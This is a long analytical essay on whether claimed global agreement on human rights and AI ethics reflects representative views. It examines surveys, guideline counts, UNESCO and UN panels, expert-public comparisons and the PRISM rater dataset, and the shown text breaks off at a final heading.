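The Mexican elites were executives, elected officials, senior civil servants, journalists and academics, the kinds of people who sit on expert panels. The gap between them and other Mexicans on hearing the term was 50 points, larger than the gap between any two of the general samples. In every sample, people with more education heard the term more often. Wealthier people also heard it more often in Colombia, Mumbai and the Moroccan cities, although in Colombia and Mumbai the very poorest heard it more than the middle class.

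Trust depends less clearly on social position. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in local rights groups averaged 0.52 across Mexico, Morocco, India and Nigeria, compared with 0.65 for religious institutions and 0.32 for politicians. Ron and Crow, in *Who trusts local human rights organizations?*, found that trust rises with familiarity with human rights but has no consistent link with socioeconomic status. However, OpenGlobalRights' *Earning the trust of human rights supporters* reports that among people who see human rights problems in their country, those with less schooling trust rights groups less. Schooling may raise trust mostly by making people more familiar with human rights. If so, a sample of graduates would greatly overstate the public's familiarity with human rights and, to a lesser extent, its trust in rights groups.

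People who are familiar with human rights are not necessarily committed to them. In Colombia, better-educated people had more contact with rights workers but took part in fewer human rights activities. Across the four countries, only 23% of respondents both had high trust in local rights groups and strongly associated human rights with social justice and protection from torture and murder.

Doise, Spini and Clémence (1999) surveyed students across countries about their attitudes to human rights. Student samples are particularly weak on this subject because education is one of the main ways people learn the vocabulary of rights. The students' agreement on the Declaration's articles could reflect what they have learnt about it in class. Hanel and Vione's comparison of students with the public gives no general formula for correcting this problem.

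### Judging language models by rights charters

The same tension between cultural breadth and human rights appears in a study of AI models. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) examined whether models whose answers are less Western conflict more with human rights. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey to five models, all now old: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, Alibaba's Qwen, and BLOOM, which was trained on 46 languages. They compared each model's answers with those of people in different countries, then checked the models' answers against the Universal Declaration and three regional charters, from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab states and Africa.

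According to the paper's summary, BLOOM and Qwen, the less WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violate human rights. The detailed results, which count an answer as a violation if it conflicts with at least one article, show a less consistent pattern. In the table, a higher correlation means that a model's answers favour Western countries more strongly.

| Model | Correlation with "Western" | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab | African |
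|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

The 2% to 4% figure matches the percentage points by which the violation rates of Qwen and BLOOM exceed GPT-4's under the Universal Declaration. Qwen's rate is level with that of GPT-3.5, the most Western model, and BLOOM's is less than two points higher. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM has fewer violations than GPT-3.5. The results therefore don't show that violations rise as models become less Western. GPT-4 did best everywhere, which might be because it was the most capable of the five models or because of how OpenAI trained it.

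The method for judging violations is also open to doubt. Zhou and colleagues used three models as judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, and counted an answer as a violation when at least two of them classified it as one. All three were also among the models being tested. To check the judges, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand against the Universal Declaration, and an expert settled their disagreements. The judges matched the final human classification 91% of the time, but violations are uncommon. If 14% of the 150 answers were violations, a judge that never reported one would still be right 86% of the time. The judges also tended to err where the two researchers had disagreed, for example over whether saying that one would rather not live next to drug addicts violates anyone's rights.

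Some verdicts look wrong. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of the right to take part in government. But the question asks what happens in a country's elections, and reporting that a government breaks a rule is not itself a violation.

Other examples involve real disagreements about values, and for these the human answers are more informative than the models'. One survey item states that a man with a girlfriend or wife should know where she is all the time. Agreement counts as a violation of dignity and equality, and among the countries compared, Kenyans were the most likely to give such an answer. Kenya is also where 94% wanted the UN to promote human rights. People can sincerely support human rights and still disagree with the people who drafted a charter about what those rights require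 at home.

The regional charters were meant to make the test less dependent on one tradition, and to some extent they do. Zhou and colleagues note that the African charter gives more room to collective rights and that the ASEAN and Arab charters emphasise state sovereignty. But officials wrote these texts too, and governments adopted them, so the charters mainly add the views of more governments. A government that stresses sovereignty may be protecting itself rather than expressing its citizens' values.

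### Three uses of agreement

People may cite worldwide agreement on human rights as evidence that the rights are correct, as a source of their legitimacy, or as a predictor of who will respect them. Each purpose requires a different sample.

When agreement is used as evidence that a rule is just, it matters more that people judge independently than that they are representative. Suppose that each person has a 60% chance of judging the rule correctly. If eleven people judge independently, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 people it is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 took their opinion from the same teacher, their agreement is no better evidence than one person's opinion, which is right 60% of the time. If each person is more often wrong than right, adding people makes the majority less likely to be right, so agreement in a society that takes slavery for granted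 is no evidence that slavery is just. A good sample for this purpose would consist of thoughtful people from traditions that have had little influence on one another. UNESCO's plan of writing to thinkers was reasonable by this standard. Its weaknesses were the shared list of rights, the many respondents with a similar education and the treatment of refusals. A representative poll of the public would not fix these weaknesses, because people who have learnt about human rights from the same international campaigns do not judge independently.

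If a rule is to be imposed on people legitimately, they have a claim to be consulted, however little they have read about rights, so a sample of philosophers is not enough. Even a perfect random sample only estimates how many people support the rule, and gives those outside the sample no part in the decision. Elections and representation are another way to give people a say, and the 1948 vote has some legitimacy of this kind. Hoover, in an essay on rereading the Declaration, describes how defenders treat its adoption as a moment of consensus that gives human rights their authority, while critics answer that powerful Western states imposed human rights on weaker societies. The absence of the colonies in 1948 supports the critics, but openDemocracy records that a much larger UN unanimously approved two binding human rights covenants in 1966. Many of those governments were undemocratic, so their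 consent is weak evidence of their citizens' consent.

To forecast compliance, researchers need to ask the people who could break the rule. For torture these are police officers, soldiers and ministers, and for AI they are mainly developers, the companies that deploy their systems, and regulators. Researchers can leave out most of the population, but they have to ask respondents what they would do when respecting a right is against their interests, because general approval of a right is a poor predictor of compliance. Mexico's elites hear about human rights constantly, yet OpenGlobalRights warns that elites are often the source of human rights problems and may only be professing support.

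The same result can therefore be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The 94% in Kenya is some evidence that Kenyans would accept a role for the UN in promoting rights, but it is hardly any evidence about whether an AI company will protect the privacy of its Kenyan users.

### Overlapping consensus, and rights without consensus

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made an influential case for human rights as a basis for AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that because people disagree deeply about morality, developers who picked the moral theory they believed to be true would impose it on everyone who believes another. He proposes instead to look for principles that people can endorse despite their differences. One of his candidates rests on what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people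 with different religions and philosophies support the same principles, each for their own reasons. A Muslim, a Confucian and a secular liberal might all oppose torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. Gabriel suggests that human rights may already have this kind of support, which would allow developers to adopt them without favouring one tradition.

An overlapping consensus does not require people to use the language of human rights. Only 20% of people around Mumbai often hear the term, but the others can still be part of the consensus if they accept the content of those rights. Views on specific practices are a harder test of agreement. In the World Values Survey data that Zhou and colleagues used, 91% of New Zealanders said that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. Most Tajik respondents chose an answer between "never" and "always"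 on the survey's ten-point scale. That range includes answers very close to "never", so the real difference may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a large part of Tajikistan's population would not rule out violence against wives, although security from violence is among the most basic rights.

Gabriel's defenders could answer that an overlapping consensus is about what people would endorse on reflection, and that Rawls meant it to hold among reasonable views, which accept others as free and equal. Someone who thinks a husband may beat his wife would then fall outside the consensus. This reply saves the theory, but if those who reject a right don't count, no survey could show that the consensus is missing, and supporters can no longer claim that the world happens to agree. The proposal is more convincing as a claim about what people with different beliefs could accept than about what they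 do accept.

Others hold that rights are binding regardless of what surveys show. The American Anthropological Association takes this position, stating that laws acknowledge human rights and do not create them. On this view, the Tajik figure is a reason to protect women in Tajikistan, not to doubt their right to protection. The position's strength is that rights exist largely to protect people from majorities, which they could not do if majority opinion in a survey could remove them.

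Anyone who believes that human rights are binding whether or not people agree with them cannot use worldwide agreement as an argument, even when the polls are favourable, and has to defend each right on its merits. They also need some way to decide what the rights are. Delegates settled the Declaration's wording on marriage by argument and vote, and a different committee might have settled it differently. AI developers have even more left to decide, because the Declaration was written for states and leaves most of a chatbot's choices open. A developer needs no survey to conclude that a chatbot must not encourage a man to beat his wife. It is harder to decide whether the chatbot should write a joke that mocks a religion, because freedom of expression favours the joke and respect for believers may count against it. Someone has to weigh the two, and believing that rights are binding does not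 determine who that should be.

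## AI ethics guidelines and international expert panels

In practice, specialists have done most of this weighing. Over the past decade, companies, governments, universities and professional bodies have published hundreds of guidelines on the ethics of AI, and committees of experts drafted many of them. Specialists are among the most educated people in any country, and those who work on AI often read the same things. Their agreement may therefore not reflect agreement among the wider public, even when guidelines from many countries name the same principles or experts from every region write a joint report.

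### Counting principles in documents

Researchers look for a consensus in guidelines by collecting the documents, labeling each passage that states a principle, and counting how many documents contain each principle. Later researchers most often compare their counts with that of Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who found 84 documents through web pages that list guidelines, Google searches and the documents' own references. They stopped collecting in April 2019 and grouped their labels into eleven principles.

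Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. Every other principle appeared in fewer than half, including dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6. Jobin and colleagues described this as an emerging global convergence on the first five principles, although no principle appeared in every document.

The 84 documents agree less than the reported convergence suggests. Transparency is missing from 11 of them, fairness from 16, responsibility and avoiding harm from 24 each, and privacy from 37. With 112 omissions in total, every document could lack at least one of the five principles. If the principles were distributed independently, only about 17 documents would contain all five. The real number is probably higher, because long documents tend to cover everything, but it can't be calculated from counts of single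 principles.

The documents came mostly from rich countries, with 20 from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. None came from China or from any country in Africa or South America. Jobin and colleagues included texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, but used English search terms, and warned that this may have skewed the collection towards English. Academic reviews are often limited by language too. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) limited their review of 172 research papers to English and dropped 13 papers they could not get in English.

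Such a count also gives every document the same weight. In Jobin and colleagues' list, a blog post by the video game software company Unity Technologies counts as much as the guidelines from the European Commission's expert group. The AI Now Institute, an American research centre, counts three times because it issued three reports.

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked in Brazil, tried to broaden the sample in *Worldwide AI ethics*. They accepted texts in English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, and sorted 200 documents from 37 countries under 17 principles. Eleven of the documents came from China and seven from Latin America, but only one came from India and one from the whole of Africa. The United States and the United Kingdom supplied 41% of the documents, compared with 40% in Jobin and colleagues' collection, which was less than half the size.

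Corrêa and colleagues suspect that their method missed much of the debate in Africa. They cite research showing that 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, and that Mauritius had its own AI strategy. A search for "AI guidelines" easily misses a privacy law, so the sampling frame depends on the kind of text as well as the language. Statements of AI principles tend to come from large companies and Western institutions.

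### The same word in different documents

Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines calling for transparency differed on what developers should disclose. Some listed source code, while others listed how developers use data, what a system cannot do, or who has invested in it. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main supporters of audits, whereas companies mostly proposed technical solutions. The guidelines also differed on whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry are responsible when something goes wrong, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

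Corrêa and colleagues give similar examples. In an Internet Society paper, fairness means that AI provides social and economic opportunities for everyone, while in a set of principles from New Zealand it means that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. A diagnostic system that only city hospitals can afford could satisfy the New Zealand definition but fail the Internet Society's. They also repeat a contrast on privacy from an earlier count, in which a 2018 Chinese white paper allows AI to obtain more information about people than they have consented to share, while an Indian discussion paper calls for the public to know enough to give effective consent.

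*The fragmentation of responsible AI* (Guy, Cox and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers make agreement look greater when they group terms together. Jobin and colleagues' category of justice and fairness also covers equality, diversity, accessibility, the right to challenge a decision and about ten other terms, and a document is counted if it mentions any one of them. Suppose a category contains ten terms, each of which appears independently in 15% of documents. Then 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of documents contain at least one of the terms. A principle can therefore look almost universal even though each term is missing from 85% of documents.

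Guidelines also tend to list principles without ranking them. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) reports the complaint that they don't resolve conflicts, such as the one between transparency and privacy. Jobin and colleagues found another conflict between some documents' calls for larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, and the aim of giving people more control over their own data, which are hard to reconcile. Two organisations could endorse the same principles and then build systems that make opposite choices.

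### What newer counts add

Guy and colleagues studied 80 documents from 66 organisations that influence how people in the United Kingdom use AI. They used the versions current in May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, and applied 31 narrower labels instead of broad principles. The table's transparency figure for Corrêa and colleagues' count comes from *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, a later analysis of what appear to be the same 200 documents.

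| | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues | Guy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 84 | 200 | 80 |
| Share from the US and UK | 40% | 41% | 68% |
| Principles or labels | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Documents with transparency | 87% | 82.5% | 76% |

The high British share is deliberate, so this count adds detail but no new evidence about the world as a whole. Fairness, labelled separately from bias and discrimination, appears in 64% of the documents, compared with 81% for Jobin and colleagues' broader category. Some of that difference may come from the choice of documents. Stakeholder involvement appears in 15 of 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies but in only 1 of 15 from higher education. Guy and colleagues conclude that the documents use the same terms for different concepts.

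Guy and colleagues' own labels are not exact either. When a third person relabelled 13 of the documents, the new labels matched the originals 73% of the time. Guy and colleagues consider this good for a list of 31 labels, but two people who each applied every label to half the documents at random would match 50% of the time.

Other recent work mostly reviews earlier studies and guidelines. Lee (2026), in *Supplementing Korean artificial intelligence ethical principles*, derived 17 principles from 37 earlier studies, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reviews counts covering between 22 and 200 guidelines. Agreement between such counts is weak confirmation because they include some of the same guidelines. For example, Jobin and colleagues' collection and Corrêa and colleagues' collection both include the guidelines of the Finnish company Tieto, the British company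 Sage and the Spanish company Telefónica.

A new count of AI ethics guidelines could cover more of the world than the one by Jobin and colleagues. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists texts that were not available to them, including the African Union's AI strategy, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Santiago Declaration for Latin America and the Caribbean, and a statement by the leaders of the BRICS countries. However, officials and specialists wrote these texts too.

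It would also be hard to tell how independent the new texts were of the old ones. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined academic articles on AI ethics in China and found 110 that referred to guidelines. More than half of these cited texts from the European Union, and about a quarter cited Chinese government documents. Citing a text doesn't imply agreement, and 37 of the articles cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Still, the same few European documents clearly reach writers far outside Europe. *Guiding the way* (2024), a study of AI guidelines in the media, warns that the dominance of North America and Europe may lead organisations elsewhere to imitate them. If drafters in twenty countries start from one influential text, finding its principles in all twenty guidelines mainly shows how widely that text has circulated.

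### UNESCO's Recommendation and the consent of states

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has a much wider geographical base than any collection of guidelines. According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), 193 member states have adopted it since November 2021. Its ten principles include familiar ones such as transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability, but also public awareness and literacy, and sustainability, which appeared in only 14 of Jobin and colleagues' 84 documents. Guy and colleagues found that 13 of 16 documents from governments and intergovernmental bodies mentioned sustainability. The apparent worldwide ranking of principles therefore depends partly on how many companies and how many governments are in the collection.

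As in UNESCO's 1947 survey, specialists played a large part. An expert group prepared the text, and UNESCO held a public consultation. Public comments can improve a draft, since a single reader may notice a problem the experts missed. But because people choose whether to comment, the comments cannot show what people in 193 countries think.

Adoption shows that governments were willing to endorse the text. It cannot measure the gap in public opinion between countries, because each state gives one answer. If 90% of people in one country and 20% in another supported a principle, both governments could still adopt it, and the record would show complete agreement. States also adhere to principles that other states developed. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) notes that Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for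 Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), although they are not members. Their governments may fully agree with the principles, or they may adhere because they value the association with OECD countries.

Adopting UNESCO's Recommendation does not guarantee that a state will act on it at home. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* found that only 14 of 50 states in the region had issued ethical guidelines on AI, either for health or across sectors. Nearly all of the 50 belong to UNESCO. Some may regulate AI in other ways, but the figure is a reason to treat adoption as an easy commitment to make. Adoption gives the Recommendation some legitimacy among governments, but it is much weaker evidence of what they will do or what their citizens want.

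### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assesses evidence about AI for governments rather than writing principles for them to adopt. But some of its subjects involve values as well as facts. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists human rights and democracy, and cultural and individual flourishing, among the seven domains of the panel's first report, published in July 2026.

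Capital FM's *UN chief submits list of individuals for AI scientific panel* (2026) reports that an open call for members of the UN's scientific panel on AI drew more than 2,600 applications. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, and the General Assembly appointed 40 members for three years on the Secretary-General's recommendation. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments or employers.

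In the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel's members "geographically diverse and gender-balanced" and praised their range of disciplines. But neither region nor discipline shows where the members trained. Forty AI experts could be citizens of forty countries and still have studied at a dozen universities in North America and Western Europe. Similarly, the Lebanese and Chinese officers of the UN's human rights commission both had American doctorates.

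Balancing a panel by nationality still has value. A member from Kenya may know which hospitals there have reliable electricity, wherever she took her doctorate, and governments may be more willing to listen to a panel that includes their citizens. But if White and Muthukrishna's findings about graduates extend to leading scientists, the panel's values will be more Western than its members' nationalities suggest. To balance background, selectors would need to consider where candidates studied, the languages they work in, who has employed them and who funds them. However, a strict quota by place of training could exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates if the universities with the best technical training are in a few countries.

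Critics have paid more attention to the panel's independence than to its members' education. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that the report names its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but doesn't disclose the amounts or declare members' interests. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges closer connections between the panel and donors who financed AI companies, though this is one outlet's investigation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension between political legitimacy, which requires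 attention to what governments want, and scientific credibility, which requires independence from them.

Tucker and colleagues also found that the report presented a uniform consensus, qualified only by the statement that "no member endorses every point", although the panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 39 members supported a statement or 21 did.

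### Comparing experts with the public

Researchers have to ask experts and other people the same questions to find out how well their priorities match. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, surveying 743 people in a sample built to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers, and 175 AI practitioners. Participants chose the five most important values from a list of twelve. They then rated values in situations such as a bank using AI to assess loan applications, and said which value developers should put first when two conflicted.

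Practitioners on average rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They chose fairness as a priority more often than the public, who put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. Among the public, women and black respondents rated the values as more important than others did, and liberal-leaning participants were more likely than conservative-leaning ones to prioritise fairness. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) reports that crowdworkers' priorities were similar to the public's, and interprets the gap between practitioners and the public as a risk for responsible development. With only 175 practitioners, small differences mean little. Even with ideal random samples of these sizes, chance could produce a gap of about 8 percentage points between practitioners and a public with the same views.

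The survey also limited the public to values that experts had chosen. Jakesch and colleagues took most of their twelve values from Jobin and colleagues' review of guidelines. In early tests, participants did not understand "non-maleficence" or "beneficence" well, so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". This made the survey clearer, but the list still left out concerns that no guideline mentions. Such a comparison can show that the public ranks the experts' values differently, but it is less able to show that the public would have chosen different values.

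A survey can also misjudge expert opinion if it reaches the wrong experts. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, a group that leaves out most of the people who build AI products. Suspecting that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers seemed less worried about human extinction than the headlines imply.

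Tech Brew (2025) gives figures that apparently come from the same survey. Of the researchers, 54% thought AI has more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two are about equal, and 9% thought the risks are greater. The most common concern was misinformation (77%), followed by the use of personal data without consent (65%). *Visions, values, voices* (2025) reports that the team collected the answers in the summer of 2024, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think after two more years of rapid progress. Without the public's answers to the same questions at the same time, the figures also do not measure a gap between researchers and the public.

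Jakesch and colleagues compared practitioners with the public only in the United States, so their results are of limited use for judging international panels. Such a panel would misstate the differences between countries only if the gap between practitioners' views and the public's varied from country to country. Researchers would have to survey both groups in many countries to find out whether it does.

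### The value of agreement among experts

Agreement among experts can count for more than agreement among the same number of randomly chosen people. Experts know things that affect what a principle would require, such as whether a system can explain its decisions, or whether making it more private would make it less accurate. They also have time to reflect. The UN panel had about four months between its first meeting and its report, whereas someone answering a survey may give a question a few seconds. Time and knowledge help most when principles conflict, because a first reaction can overlook a consequence the respondent would care about.

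Shared training reduces the value of this agreement when it passes on assumptions that nobody has tested. Chemists who learnt from the same textbooks agree about the composition of water, and their agreement is trustworthy because experiments would have exposed a mistake. But experts who learnt from the same teachers that individual consent is the core of privacy may all overlook families or villages that expect to decide together, and no experiment will correct them.

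A standard formula shows how much shared error costs. Suppose each of n members gives a judgment with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two members have a correlation of r. The variance of the panel's average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With m independent members, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

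m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 members and r = 0.3, this is 40 ÷ 12.7, or about 3.

| Correlation r | 10 members | 40 members | 80 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 16.2 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When members' errors correlate at 0.3, doubling the panel from 40 members to 80 adds almost nothing, and no panel of any size could be worth more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, independent opinions. Averaging cancels out individual mistakes but not shared ones. Ten members whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth more than eighty whose errors correlate at 0.3. Likewise, if guideline authors' errors also correlated at 0.3, the 200 documents in Corrêa and colleagues' collection would be worth barely more than Jobin and colleagues' 84.

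By the same formula, a panel drawn from many countries can still provide few independent opinions if most of its members share a background. Suppose that all 40 members come from different countries, but 30 trained in one tradition and their errors correlate at 0.4, while every other pair correlates at 0.05. The average correlation is about 0.25, so the panel is equivalent to roughly 4 independent opinions. The 10 members from outside the tradition would be equivalent to about 7 on their own. Adding the other 30 makes the simple average less reliable because their shared error outweighs the rest. Such a panel could give the 30 less weight or report the two groups separately.

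All these correlations, including 0.3, are assumptions rather than estimates for the UN panel or any other. Estimating r would require each member's answers to many questions, recorded before the members discussed them. One question is not enough, because a shared error on it would look the same as well-founded agreement. For factual questions, such as forecasts about AI, researchers could wait for the outcomes, calculate each member's errors and see how often pairs were wrong in the same direction.

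Answers to questions of value cannot be checked against an outcome. Researchers could instead recruit several panels with similar expertise, each from a different educational tradition, and ask them all the same questions. If answers were similar within each panel but differed widely between panels, the correlation within a tradition, r, would be high. This would still measure r only relative to the traditions included. It would not detect an assumption shared by experts in all of them, which researchers could find only by asking non-experts.

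## The PRISM dataset and the people paid to rate AI answers

AI companies already collect judgments from non-experts by paying annotators to compare or score their models' answers. Some annotators follow written instructions on what makes a good answer, and others go by their own taste. Their judgments change a model's behaviour more directly than an ethics guideline can, so it is important to know who the annotators are.

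### How ratings change a model

In the usual reward model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. When developers train the assistant on these scores, they penalise it for moving too far from the original model. The strength of the penalty is usually written β. For a request with only two possible answers, the theoretical result of this training is:

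odds of giving A = original odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of annotators who prefer A. The table applies when the original model gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1.

| Annotators who prefer A | How often the trained assistant gives A |
|---|---|
| 45% | 12% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |

Real training stops short of this optimum, and real requests have far more than two possible answers. But the calculation shows how training can make an assistant give one answer almost every time, even when only a narrow majority of raters prefer it. If a company replaced a pool in which 45% of raters prefer A with one in which 55% do, the assistant would switch from usually giving B to usually giving A.

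Some of the first annotator pools were small. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares the pools used for several early models. For one Anthropic model, 28 people in the United States supplied more than 80% of the ratings. OpenAI used 40 annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 17 of the 19 who described themselves had a degree. Of those who gave a country, 22% were from the Philippines and 22% from Bangladesh, so the pool was not especially Western. DeepMind used 533 people, all in the United Kingdom.

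### What PRISM's participants did

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to record who gave each rating as well as the rating itself. In November and December 2023 they paid 1,500 people £9 an hour through Prolific, a website where people take part in online studies. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and use of AI, and wrote a few sentences on how an AI system should behave.

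Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk to the models. They were asked to have six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something connected with their values, and two on something that divides people in their community. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, so that people would not anchor later ratings on earlier ones. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

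Participants could only choose among answers that the models gave, and researchers at Meta later found those answers too alike to reveal some preferences.

Participants in the survey agreed more about whether an AI system should be factually accurate, fluent and helpful than about whether it should reflect their own values. They rated the importance of each quality, again on a hidden scale. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

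### What "75 countries" means

Kirk and colleagues report that participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. Their table of countries lists 74 places of birth and 37 of residence, so both totals seem to count "prefer not to say" as a country. The difference between birth and residence matters much more. The table below gives the regional shares. Its residence figures are sums of the country totals.

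| Region | Born there | Living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| United Kingdom | 19.5% | 22.7% |
| Rest of Europe | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 8.6% | 9.9% |
| Africa | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Asia, outside the Middle East | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Middle East | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Canada | 3.3% | 3.6% |

Nobody in the sample lived in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria or Brazil, which together hold nearly half of the world's population. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria and nine in India, but all had moved away. No participant still lived in 40 of the 74 places where participants were born. Only 109 people, or 7% of the sample, were born in those 40 places.

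The recruitment rules should have excluded these 109 people. Kirk and colleagues wanted to avoid a sample of expatriates, so they accepted only workers whose Prolific profile gave the same country for birth and residence. About 12% of participants then reported different countries of birth and residence in the survey, perhaps because their profiles were out of date. The figure of 75 countries therefore depends heavily on migrants whom the rules were meant to exclude.

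Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe PRISM as covering one country in Africa, two in South America and an unidentified one in Asia. This roughly fits the recruitment drives, which covered South Africa, Mexico, Chile and a group labelled only "Asia". That group had 18 people, which equals the total number of participants who lived in Japan (11) and South Korea (7). Apart from those in Israel, the only other participants in these regions were one person each in Tanzania, Lesotho and Uruguay.

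Prolific's membership explains most of these gaps. Of the roughly 100,600 workers who spoke fluent English and still lived where they were born, 70% were in the United States or the United Kingdom. All 6,584 of those in Africa were in South Africa, and only 32 were in Asia. Kirk and colleagues set quotas to spread the sample across regions, which reduced the American and British share to 48%.

The study also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone. The sample was highly educated. Of the 1,500 participants, 59% had a degree and only 43 had left school without completing secondary education.

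In the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country. Attacks on their website interrupted some participants, whose places went to others before they came back. The British sample therefore grew to 341 people and the American sample to 386. The researchers later cut them to 243 and 230 to fit the census better. Some groups' shares were still off by up to about 7 percentage points, with too few older people in the British sample and too many white people in the American one. Neither sample was matched on education, income or politics.

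### Letting different panels choose the model

Kirk and colleagues used these two samples to test whether it matters who gives the ratings. Training a new model for every possible panel would have been too expensive, so each simulated panel picked whichever of the 21 existing models had the highest average rating among its members. For the American test, they drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people at random from the matched sample, and other panels of 100 consisting only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over. They then calculated how satisfied the whole sample would be with each panel's choice, and how satisfied three groups within it would be, namely participants who were not men, those who were not white and those under 45.

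Small panels were more likely than large ones to choose a model that the whole sample liked less. Panels of 100 men also did worse for the whole sample than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people seemed to do better for the whole sample than mixed ones, but they left non-white participants worse off. One possible reason is that most of the sample was white, so an all-white panel picked the majority's favourite more reliably. An organisation that looked only at average satisfaction would have judged the all-white panel better.

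No choice of panel could have satisfied everyone. The most popular model among Americans won 45% of the conversations in which it appeared, well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers, but participants still preferred another model more often than not. Results in the British sample were similar.

Panels of men and panels of women in the experiment may have chosen different models because they asked about different things, and the ratings cannot separate this from a difference in taste. The groups were also small. The main limitation is that the experiment compares groups within two culturally similar countries, so it cannot show how far an American panel would misjudge what people in Kenya or India want.

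PRISM provides only weak evidence of regional differences. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and a model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. But even with random samples of 100 participants, the rankings varied so much that the top ten models were hard to tell apart. Only 60 participants were born in Asia, so chance could account for much of a seven-place difference.

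### What later studies found in the same people

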